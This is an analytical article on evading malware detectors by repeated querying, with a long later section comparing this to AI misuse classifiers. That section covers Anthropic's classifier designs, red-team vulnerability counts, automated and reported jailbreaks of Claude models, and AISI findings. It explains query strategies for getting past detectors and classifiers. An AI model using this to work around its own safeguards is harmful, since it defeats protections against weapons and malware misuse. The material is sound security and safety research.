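The cheapest version of Cruciferra costs about 56 times as much as Cryptex Lite did, but the products are too different for this gap to measure the effect of police action. Cruciferra is designed to avoid several layers of modern security software, including behaviour monitoring, and better defences alone could have raised the price. The price range in The Record is also hard to compare with the others, because the article describes crypting as a way of testing malware, with a price that depended on the number of tests. A fairer comparison would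 use the price of one product, with the same features, before and after a takedown.

Higher prices would probably affect beginners most, because $450 a month is harder to justify for someone who hopes to steal a few hundred dollars than for a ransomware group. AVCheck's closure would also have had little effect on a customer like the Ryuk developer, who already had accounts at several services.

Customers like him could also test in private, and the lab that Sophos discovered shows that some criminals do. A crypter seller can also test files for his customers, who then pay for a disguised file and never need to visit a scanner. This makes a move to private tools plausible, but it doesn't show that takedowns caused it. Criminals had built private collections of antivirus products before Scan4You closed.

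If testing moves into private tools, investigators will lose a useful source of information. A criminal who tests malware on his own offline computer produces neither the lookups that exposed Scan4You's customers nor the account records that police took from AVCheck. Investigators who find a large public scanner therefore have a reason to collect evidence from it before closing it, as the Dutch police did for several years, but its customers can keep testing malware in the meantime.

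## Research on evading a detector by querying it, 2005 to 2024

An attacker may need thousands of queries to get a file past a detector if he ignores its earlier verdicts, but far fewer if he uses each verdict to choose the next file. Researchers began to analyze this difference mathematically in 2005, first for spam filters and later for malware detectors.

### What blind retrying costs

An attacker who submits random variants of a file until one passes needs 1/p tries on average, if each variant independently passes with probability p. Against one engine that catches 20% of fresh variants, p is 0.8 and the average is 1.25 tries.

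A customer who wants a "fully undetectable" file needs it to pass every engine. If 35 engines, about as many as Scan4You had, each independently caught 20% of fresh variants (an invented rate), the probability that a variant would pass all of them would be 0.8³⁵, or about 1 in 2,465. At Scan4You's price of $0.15 a scan, finding one would cost the attacker about $370 on average. He could instead buy the $30 bulk plan, whose 100,000 scans would be enough to find about 40 clean variants, at about $0.74 each.

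Half of such attackers would succeed within about 1,700 scans, but an unlucky one in 20 would need more than 7,300. Attackers also have to make the variants. Disguising a file cost at least $1 in 2007, so 2,465 variants would cost far more than the scans. Blind retrying therefore makes sense mainly for someone who can produce variants automatically.

Real antivirus engines are not independent, because some vendors license another company's engine or share data with competitors. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) allowed for this when they used antivirus verdicts to label files in *EMBER2024*, a large public dataset for testing malware detectors. They labeled a file malicious only if at least five products without known ties of this kind flagged it.

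Such ties help the attacker, because an extra engine makes evasion harder only if it catches files that the others miss. If the 35 engines formed seven groups of five that always agreed, p would be 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, and the attacker would need fewer than five tries on average. If all 35 always agreed, he would need 1.25, as with a single engine. In principle, engines could also complement each other, and five that each caught a different fifth of the variants would together catch them all.

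The variants may not be independent either. If they all come from one crypter and an engine recognises its stub, the engine detects them all, and the attacker could pay for 10,000 scans without finding a clean file. He needs a different crypter, and the formula 1/p doesn't estimate how long he will take to find one.

### Why benchmarks can overstate protection

Testing before release also changes which malware reaches victims. Suppose a detector catches 99% of 10,000 new variants. The attacker discards the 9,900 it flagged and releases the other 100. The detector catches none of these, at least until its maker updates it. A laboratory that tested the same detector on all 10,000 variants would correctly report a 99% detection rate, but 9,900 of those files would never reach customers.

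If attackers had tested half of all released malware to make sure it evaded this detector, and the detector caught 99% of the rest, its detection rate in use would be 49.5%. The drop is probably smaller for a full antivirus product, which may still stop the malware when it runs.

Joyce and colleagues built a test set that comes close to measuring this effect. They collected over 3.2 million files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Apart from their ordinary training and test files, they set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of the site's roughly 70 engines flagged at first. They knew these files were malicious because enough engines flagged them when VirusTotal rescanned them at least 30 days later.

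The researchers trained a machine-learning detector on the ordinary files, then compared how well it separated harmless files from ordinary malware and from malware that had passed every engine. One of their measures, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one. It was 0.997 for ordinary malware and 0.954 for the malware that had passed every engine, so the detector ranked about 3 pairs in 1,000 wrongly in the first case and 46 in the second.

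A second measure reflects how many alarms are correct as the threshold falls and the detector catches more malware. It fell much further, from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of the fall comes from the test having 48 harmless files for every malicious one, while the ordinary test had equal numbers. But this imbalance can't explain the whole fall, because the measure was still 0.899 when Joyce and colleagues tested malware from families the detector had never seen, and malicious files were even rarer in that test, at about 1 in 113.

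Nobody knows how many of the 6,315 files had been tested before release. Some may have passed the commercial engines only because they were new. But the detector in this study was not one of VirusTotal's engines, so nobody could have chosen the files for their ability to pass it. Files that had passed the commercial engines were still harder for it to detect, as one would expect if detectors share weaknesses.

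The dataset may also include malicious programs labelled as harmless, an error that is difficult to avoid. The researchers labelled a file harmless if no engine flagged it on the later scan, so they would have mislabelled any malicious program whose disguise lasted that long.

### Lowd and Meek's spammer

An attacker who retries blindly ignores what each failed attempt reveals about the detector. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who uses that information. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker already knew exactly how the detector worked. Lowd and Meek's attacker knows which features the detector examines, such as the words in an email, but has to query the detector to learn how much each one matters.

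The attacker starts with one message that the detector flags and one that passes. He can submit any combination of features and receives only the label. He also has an ideal message, the one that would sell his product best, and every change to it has a cost. Lowd and Meek write the total cost as

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢ*|

where xᵢ is the value of feature i in the message he sends, xᵢ* is its value in the ideal message, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the name of the product would cost a spammer more than removing an ordinary word. His aim is to find a message that passes at the lowest cost, or close to it. Without a cost function the problem would be trivial, because he already has a message that passes but does not advertise anything.

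A linear detector multiplies each feature of a message by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features can take any value, an attacker can find the boundary between passing and flagged messages by repeated halving. He takes two messages that differ in only one feature, one that passes and one that is flagged, and submits a message halfway between them. The verdict shows which half contains the boundary. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the original interval.

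Repeating this search for each feature reveals their relative weights. With 100 features and ten halvings each, this takes roughly 1,000 queries. The attacker then changes the single feature with the most weight for its cost. Lowd and Meek proved that he can get as close as he likes to the lowest cost with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Polynomial growth is like that of a square or a cube, whereas with exponential growth each extra feature might double the work.

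Many features are binary, such as whether a word appears in a message. For these, even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. The attacker can still evade the detector without knowing this. If all changes are equally undesirable to him, he can find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again using a polynomial number of queries.

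The researchers tried this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list:

- with a list of 23,000 English words, the median number of queries was 261,000 for one filter and 119,000 for the other;
- with lists of 1,000 words, the medians were between 9,000 and 25,000;
- in the worst case, the attack took almost 6.5 million queries.

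More than half of the messages that the attack found had a cost within 17% of the minimum, and none had a cost more than 50% above it. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a suitable starting pair, which were 16.3% of runs with one filter and 27.6% with the other. Lowd and Meek had designed their method to be easy to analyse, and thought that someone who knew the field could use far fewer queries.

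At Scan4You's bulk rate, 261,000 scans would have cost about $78. Sending that many queries might be much less practical for a spammer who has to email each one to his own test account.

### From straight boundaries to curved ones

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010; journal version 2012) extended the theory to detectors with curved boundaries, provided that the flagged region or the passing region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a ring. A linear detector is a special case in which both regions are convex.

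The attack is easier to picture with just two features and a convex flagged region. The files with a cost of at most C form a diamond around the file the attacker would ideally use. He queries its four corners. If the detector flags all four, convexity guarantees that it flags everything inside the diamond, so the lowest cost of evasion is more than C. If one corner passes, he has a file that evades the detector at cost C. He can then narrow his estimate of the lowest cost by repeating the test with a larger diamond if all four corners were flagged, or a smaller one if any passed.

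With D features the diamond has 2D corners, so each round takes at most 2D queries. The number of rounds depends on how much the attacker knows at the start and how close to the lowest cost he wants to get. If his lower and upper estimates differ by a factor R, and he will accept a cost up to a fraction ε above the minimum, he needs

L = log₂(log₂ R / log₂(1 + ε))

rounds, rounded up. If R is 1,024 and he accepts 10% above the minimum, L is 7. With 100 features he therefore needs at most 1,400 queries. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee such a result with fewer queries than there are features, which is 100 in this example.

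The dataset from Joyce and colleagues describes each Windows program with 2,568 numerical features. The same search over that many features would take at most about 36,000 queries, or $11 at Scan4You's bulk rate. These figures only illustrate scale, since an attacker cannot set the features freely and a real malware detector may not have a convex region.

When only the passing region is convex, the attack still counts as efficient in theory but needs far more queries in practice. The method for this case uses random sampling, and its number of queries grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of features. For 100 features, that is 10 billion queries before constants and smaller factors.

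This second case applies to someone who wants to pass several linear detectors at once. The files that pass any one detector form a convex region, and the files that pass all of them lie in the overlap of these regions, which is also convex. A CAV service makes evasion easier by reporting each engine's verdict separately, so the customer can study one engine at a time.

The number of queries needed also depends on the definition of cost. The reachable files form a diamond when cost is the sum of the costs of separate changes. If cost is instead straight-line distance, they form a ball, which the corners of a diamond describe poorly. For a convex flagged region with 100 features, Nelson and colleagues' lower bound for getting within 10% of the minimum cost is then more than 10³⁷ queries in the worst case.

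That bound applies to an attacker who insists on a near-minimal change. A criminal may accept any working file that passes, so the bound offers defenders limited reassurance. The theory also implies that a detector can be hard to copy without being hard to evade. Reconstructing the whole boundary of a convex region can take exponentially many queries, but an attacker needs to find only one place where a small change gets past it.

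### What a score reveals

Some machine-learning detectors return a score along with the verdict. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a change lowers a file's score from 0.92 to 0.85. The detector still flags the file, so an attacker who sees only the verdict doesn't know whether the change helped. If the attacker can also see the score, they know that it did and can build on it.

If a linear detector returns the exact weighted total, an attacker can learn every weight with one query for the starting file and one for each feature. With 100 features, that takes 101 queries, instead of the roughly 1,000 needed if the detector returns only labels.

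The customer of a CAV service gets something similar even if every engine returns only a label, because the number of engines that flag his file works as a score from 0 to 35. In the invented example, seven engines flag the average variant. If the customer could get the file past one engine at a time without changing the other engines' results, each of the seven would take 1.25 tries on average, and he would need about ten scans instead of 2,465. Real changes often affect several engines at once, so he will rarely need so few.

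### Experiments on malware detectors

*Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) compared attacks using scores with attacks using labels on two public detectors. One detector combined many decision trees, and the other was a neural network that read a program's raw bytes. Both judged files without running them. An automated search altered 500 malicious programs in ways that should not affect how they run. The table gives the best results for the more effective of two kinds of change.

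| What the attacker saw | Most queries per file | Still detected by the decision trees | Still detected by the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, larger set of 15,000 malicious files | None | 95% | 69% |
| Score | 500 | 14% | 4% |
| Label only | 30 | 31% | 4% |
| Label only | 500 | 21% | 4% |

The score helped against the decision trees, but hiding it would not have protected either detector. Thirty labels were enough to get more than two-thirds of the files past the stronger one. Scores helped much less here than in the linear example, probably because the researchers started with changes that were already likely to work, so their search needed little guidance.

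The search also used a cost function that penalized larger changes to a file, as in Lowd and Meek's theory. When the researchers made this penalty much heavier, the decision trees still detected 57% of the files after 500 queries that returned scores. Evasion is easier for an attacker who does not care how large the changes are.

One query to the decision trees took about 0.6 seconds, so 500 queries took five minutes. Earlier methods were slower or needed more preparation. Demetrio and colleagues describe one that used about 1,600 queries on average to train its search program, and another that took almost four minutes for 100 queries because it ran each altered file to check that it still worked.

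*Adversarial EXEmples* (2020), a survey with experiments, had more mixed results. It allowed 3,000 queries and compared several query methods with attacks that had full access to the detector's internals. The query attacks generally did worse. For some methods, the detection rate fell only gradually as the queries accumulated, and one detector resisted every method but one. More queries might have helped but, according to the survey, could become unsustainable. However, one method used queries to evade a neural network that it had failed to evade with full access.

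Together these experiments suggest that the choice of changes matters at least as much as the number of queries. They used research models that examined only stored files, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work against complete antivirus products.

### Practising on a surrogate

An attacker can avoid most queries to the real target by practising on a surrogate, a detector he controls. He may train his own or download a public one. His queries stay hidden from the vendor, as with a private copy of an antivirus product, and he can also see the surrogate's scores. He then submits the finished file to the real target, hoping that the two detectors have similar weaknesses.

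Demetrio and colleagues tested how well files altered to evade a surrogate detector also evade commercial products. They altered 200 malicious files to evade the public decision-tree detector and submitted them to VirusTotal, which then had 70 engines. On average, 46.6 engines flagged an original file and 34.5 flagged the altered version. The altered files therefore evaded about 12 more engines each, but they were still far from fully undetectable.

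The surrogate contributed less than even the figure of 12 suggests. When the researchers made random changes to the same files without consulting any detector, the average fell to 40.8, so almost half of the improvement required no practice against a detector.

The averages combine very different results for individual products. One engine detected 93.5% of the original files, 85.5% after random changes, and 30.5% after practice on the surrogate. Another engine's detection rate fell from 85% to 46% after random changes and to 43.5% after practice, a difference of only 2.5 points. A third still detected 68% of the files, down from 85%. The surrogate was presumably more similar to the first product than to the other two.

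If each altered file has a 69.5% chance of passing, an attacker who cares about only the first product needs about 1.4 submissions to it on average. He may have queried the surrogate hundreds of times for each submission, but the vendor sees none of those queries.

Surrogates are less reliable in some other fields. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) report in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* that attacks prepared on a surrogate often fail against intrusion detectors, which search network traffic for signs of an attack. They say this is because traffic differs between networks and its features depend on one another.

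### Random, hidden and distorted answers

A defender may try to make queries less informative by adding randomness, so that the same file does not always get the same verdict. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that this can make the defender more vulnerable to an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly.

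If a randomised detector flags a file with probability p on each independent submission, the chance that it flags all N submissions is pᴺ. When p is 0.95, the attacker has a 5% chance of getting through on a single try, but a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries. A fixed detector that flags the file once will flag it every time. Experiments with image classifiers confirmed the effect. The randomised version became less accurate than a fixed version as the number of attempts grew.

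If every submission is itself an attack, such as an email to a victim, the attacker needs only one to get past the detector. A customer of a counter-antivirus service is testing a file before using it. Randomness in the detector makes that test less reliable, because a file that passes may still be caught on the victim's computer, although the customer can repeat the test to estimate how often the file gets through.

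Repeating queries also restores most of the information that a guided search needs. Suppose the detector gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time. An attacker who halves an interval ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer and discarding the half that contains the boundary. If he repeats each query five times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a mistake falls to about 8%. Using 50 queries instead of ten would add little cost at Scan4You's prices.

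Lucas and colleagues argue that defenders should avoid randomness where they can, because the useful part of a randomised defence usually works without the randomness. Their results only partly support this. Under attack, one image classifier was 88% accurate with fresh random noise each time, but 67% accurate when it reused the same noise. Switching between two fixed noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns matched the original defence.

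Choosing at random between different detectors also has a drawback. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) summarises research which found that the best policy tends to be either not to randomise or to choose each detector with equal probability, using the less accurate ones as often as the more accurate ones.

The misleading patterns that Yang and colleagues added to ClamAV avoid the problem with resubmission, because an unchanged file gets the same verdict each time. They also hinder the attacker far more than the fivefold increase in queries in the example above.

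An antivirus product can't easily hide its verdict completely, because the user will notice that it blocked his file. Lowd and Meek's spammer can also see whether his message arrives. A network intrusion detector doesn't have to answer the person it is watching, but Ennaji and colleagues assume that he can still learn something from signals such as response time. These signals are less reliable than a verdict, so the attacker has to repeat his queries, as he would with a randomised detector. Their paper treats this kind of probing as a threat to defend against and does not show how often real attackers use it.

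A detector that returns scores can also distort them while leaving the label unchanged. Fu, Guo and Luo (*Dashed Line Defense*, 2026) tested an earlier defence of this type on image classifiers. The classifier kept 61.7% accuracy under an ordinary attack, but only 41.5% when the attacker adapted the search to the distortion. They then designed a less predictable distortion that worked better against such attackers. They point out that this distortion does not affect attackers who use only labels. The malware experiments suggest that labels can be enough to evade a detector.

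### Where the theory stops applying

The theory for convex regions does not cover decision trees and neural networks, because the regions they flag can have holes and separate islands. An attacker who finds that every corner of his diamond is flagged can no longer conclude that everything inside it is flagged too, so he loses the guarantee that his solution is close to the smallest change that evades detection. This does not protect the detector, because he may be able to reach a hole with a smaller change than any the theory would have led him to.

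A more serious obstacle is that the changed file has to work. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker query any point, including combinations of features that no real file could have. They acknowledge that the attacker would have to turn each point back into a legitimate object, which is generally difficult. A program can't be changed as gradually as the brightness of an image, because it can't contain a fraction of a function call.

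In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) ran three well-known query attacks, originally designed for other kinds of data such as images, against a neural network for detecting malware. They reversed any change that would be impossible in a working program, and none of the attacks then succeeded. In the paper's main experiments, however, attacks designed for software evaded detectors that kept no record of earlier queries, using only the labels the detectors returned.

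The result shows that success rates from image research should not be assumed to apply to malware, but also that the obstacle can be overcome. Even the successful attacks operated on lists of features and followed rules about which changes were allowed. Rashid and Such did not run altered programs to check that they still worked as intended.

The papers by Lowd and Meek and by Nelson and colleagues also assume that the detector stays the same during the search. If the vendor updates it partway through, earlier answers may no longer show where the boundary is. An update is more likely during a longer search. At 0.6 seconds a query, 500 queries take five minutes, while the 261,000 in Lowd and Meek's slowest median case would take almost two days. An attacker with a disconnected copy can prevent it from updating, but the file he finds may then fail against the version his victims use.

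The attacker's queries have to reach the part of the product that will eventually judge the file. Demetrio and colleagues altered programs without affecting how the programs behave when run, and they say their attack would not work against a detector that runs the file and watches its behaviour. They suggest that other kinds of change might extend the attack to such detectors, but they did not test any.

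## AI misuse classifiers as detectors that attackers can query, 2025 and 2026

An AI company runs its AI system on its own servers and can screen requests there, whereas an antivirus vendor has to give its customers a copy of its detector. An attacker therefore has to send every query to the AI company. He still learns whether each request was blocked, because he gets either an answer or a refusal, and he can reword a blocked request and try again.

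The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write computer code. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around this training. A universal jailbreak is a single way of prompting that gets answers to many forbidden requests. A misuse classifier is a further safeguard that checks what the user sends, or what the model answers, and blocks exchanges that look harmful.

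The best-documented misuse classifiers belong to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed specifically to stop universal jailbreaks. They reasoned that an untrained person trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell correct answers from wrong ones. A trick that works on one question would be of little help to that person, but a universal jailbreak would in effect remove the model's safeguards.

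### How written rules become a detector

An antivirus vendor usually needs a sample of malware before it can write a signature. Anthropic generates its own samples to train its classifier, starting from a list of rules in ordinary language that it calls a constitution. The rules cover permitted subjects as well as forbidden ones. For chemical weapons, they allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. The samples of permitted subjects train the classifier not to block everything that mentions a chemical.

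Anthropic then builds the training data in several steps:

- a language model without safety training writes requests that cover the rules, along with answers to them;
- another model removes any refusals that have slipped in;
- software makes many variants of each example, for instance by translating it, rephrasing it or combining it with a known jailbreak;
- a model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones;
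- the team adds a large collection of harmless text, so that the classifier also learns what ordinary use looks like.

If a new threat appears, the company can add a rule and generate examples of it before anyone has tried it.

The 2025 system used an input classifier to check the user's prompt and an output classifier to check the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore start reading without waiting for a check at the end. The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could miss an answer written in a private code that the prompt had set up. The team also trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up such codes.

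### What 183 attackers found

Anthropic tested an early version by red-teaming, which means inviting people to attack a system to expose its weaknesses. It chose 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a prompting method that got the model to answer them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

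A language model graded the answers against checklists based on how an unguarded model would respond. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. None of the participants' 113 reports contained answers that counted for all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no participant answered more than six questions, even with all their reports combined.

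Anthropic had described the system's design to the participants, and for most of the programme they could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed the grading. A real attacker would have neither advantage. A customer of a CAV service also learns reliably whether his file passed, but someone who gets past a misuse classifier knows only that the model has answered. If he needed the model's expertise, he may not be able to tell whether the answer is any good.

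This early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to sell. A later version, built to block content about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38 percentage points compared with the model without classifiers. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But these attempts came from a prepared collection, and nobody adjusted them in response to the new classifier's decisions. The later version, which customers might have tolerated, had therefore passed only this easier kind of test, and the evidence from human attackers came from tests of the early version.

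A mistake in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model caused what at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak in one report. The mistake let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

### Reading the question and the answer together

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in the earlier design. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a forbidden request through a harmless-looking text, where the input classifier missed them. Others got the model to answer in riddles or substitute words, which looked innocent to a classifier that had not read the prompt. Both tricks resemble a crypter, because the harmful content is readable only after something puts it back together.

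A crypter restores the original program exactly, but disguising a question can make the model's answer worse. When the researchers tried two disguises on a test of difficult science questions, the model answered 49% correctly with one and 32.3% with the other, compared with 74.2% without a disguise. An attacker who gets past the classifier this way may therefore get much worse answers. The researchers find this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

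Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, so the team added a cheaper classifier to screen all traffic first and pass only suspicious exchanges to the stronger one. A false alarm at the first stage wastes some computing time but does not lead to a refusal, so the team could make that stage very sensitive. It passed on about 10% of traffic. Together with other improvements, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier alone. Microsoft Defender's local software similarly refers unclear files to the company's servers.

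In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple detector that reads the language model's internal calculations. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. At each token the probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The system averages the probe's results over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word does not raise an alarm. The model has already computed the activations, which makes the probe almost free. In an example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

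The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. For these exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, so an attacker cannot get past the second stage just by fooling the classifier.

Lowd and Meek's 2005 proof that an attacker can evade a linear detector efficiently does not apply to users of an AI model, even though the probe is linear. In the proof, the attacker can set each feature freely. A user can choose only which words to send, and never sees the activations those words produce.

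### Counting vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues compared four classifier designs by having red-teamers try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The table combines their vulnerability counts with their figures for refusals and compute.

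| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the earlier pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
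| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

A count per thousand queries is a suitable measure for an attacker who can retry, because he can discard the attempts the classifier blocks, just as a malware author discards the variants a scanner flags. He can also reuse a successful jailbreak for other questions. The provider's protection comes from how much searching he has to do to find one. The red-teamers needed about 53,000 queries to find each high-risk vulnerability in the earliest design and 198,000 to find the only one in the latest.

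The red-teamers learned from refusals, so the rate is not a fixed chance of success per query, and a more skilled group might need far fewer attempts. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but experts outside the programme did. According to the paper, they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The counts are also small. If the latest design had been no better than the earliest, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. In the three newer designs together, they found eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the earliest design's rate. This is better evidence of progress, but eight is too few to rank the newer designs reliably. The tests also differed in the model behind the classifier and in some of the questions and payments.

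Red-teamers found four attacks on the earliest design that drew answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model's, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. They found none on the latest design in about 1,736 hours of testing, and its single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

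*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack succeeded against such classifiers. The attack ran on accounts exempt from bans, raised many flags and took about 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as the human red-teamers sent to the latest design in the table.

Most of the reduction in refusals came before the redesign. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of exchanges. At a rate of 0.05%, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would refuse 5,000 of them, some with good reason. The clearest gain is that the latest design needs only 3.5% of the extra computing that the older pair of classifiers needed.

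### What the classifiers block on newer models

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted organisations. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers for cyberattacks, which Anthropic says should block requests for help with developing malware, getting past antivirus products, and packing or obfuscating programs. These classifiers are detectors too, so a criminal who asks Fable 5 to do a crypter's job is querying them for help with evading antivirus products.

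The same classifiers should allow debugging, patching and the analysis of existing malware, but they block most requests for penetration testing, which is legal with the client's permission. A court can check for that permission by examining the contract and questioning the people who signed it. A classifier has only the text of the conversation, where anyone can claim that a client has agreed. Anthropic says it will block such work on Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate.

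Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only tasks that were not dangerous. The margin also blocks some customers' ordinary work, just as lowering an antivirus threshold causes more false alarms.

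Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. After learning of this, the US government put export controls on both models on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

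Anthropic has since loosened other safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which the company published on August 7, 2026, describes an update that reduced biology-related "fallbacks" by about 85% in its tests. In a fallback, the system hands a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is better than a refusal for a customer with a harmless question.

The next version, Claude Fable 5.1, followed on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes cyber safeguards with the same structure as the latest design in the table. A probe screens all traffic, and a second model helps judge what the probe passes on. Anthropic trained the second model mostly on long tasks that the AI carries out in many steps, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

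### How far the tests reach

To test Fable 5.1's safeguards, Anthropic used a language model as the attacker. The model could make 400 calls, was told after each one whether the safeguards had blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. This imitates an attacker much better than a fixed list of prompts does. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

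Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported ten sessions in which testers split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions ended with a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the missing steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. Even so, the classifiers had no harmful exchange to flag in these sessions, because the requests were harmful only in combination. Another outside tester, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

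These two outside tests together used about 2% as many queries as the automated attack that Davies and colleagues reported. They are good evidence about people who try for a few days, but weak evidence about an attacker who can automate the search and keep his accounts open. SC Media reports an even easier test at Fable 5's launch, in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards and they blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks. This shows only that the classifiers recognise undisguised requests.

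Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The word has a particular meaning in the company's draft severity scale, which adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could obtain it.

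A jailbreak that requires months of specialist work scores zero on the last of these. A powerful jailbreak that only a few experts know could therefore be rated below critical, although Anthropic can raise a rating if it thinks the formula underestimates the danger. The company does not claim that its safeguards are unbreakable.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results for models from several companies. In December 2025 the UK government summarised two years of this work, saying that safeguards were improving but that every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

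AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including in tasks where the model acts over several turns. The results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 can't be used to rank the two companies' safeguards, because the testers, tasks and time differed. In November 2026 AISI published a case study of a related problem, in which the choice of attack made an evaluation of AI monitors misleading.

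### Antivirus engines and misuse classifiers compared

To compare prices, suppose a user sends 500 tokens and receives 500. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives Fable 5.1's base price as $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received. The request would cost 0.5 cents and the reply 2.5 cents.

| | Antivirus engine | AI misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
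| Who holds the detector | Every customer has the local part, and the vendor keeps the rest | The provider, unless it publishes the classifier |
| Who sees the queries | Nobody else if the attacker tests offline, otherwise the vendor or the operator of a CAV service | The provider sees all of them |
| Price per query | $0.15 for a single scan at Scan4You, or as little as $0.0003 in bulk, with 30 or more engines | About 3 cents for a short exchange with Fable 5.1, more for a long task |
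| What a refusal reveals | The engine recognised something in the file, and a multi-engine scan shows how many engines did | Something in the exchange crossed a threshold, or the model itself declined |
| Speed of updates | Fast for the vendor's servers, slower for customers' copies, and never for a disconnected copy | One change reaches every user at once, though training a new classifier took up to 18 days in June 2026 |
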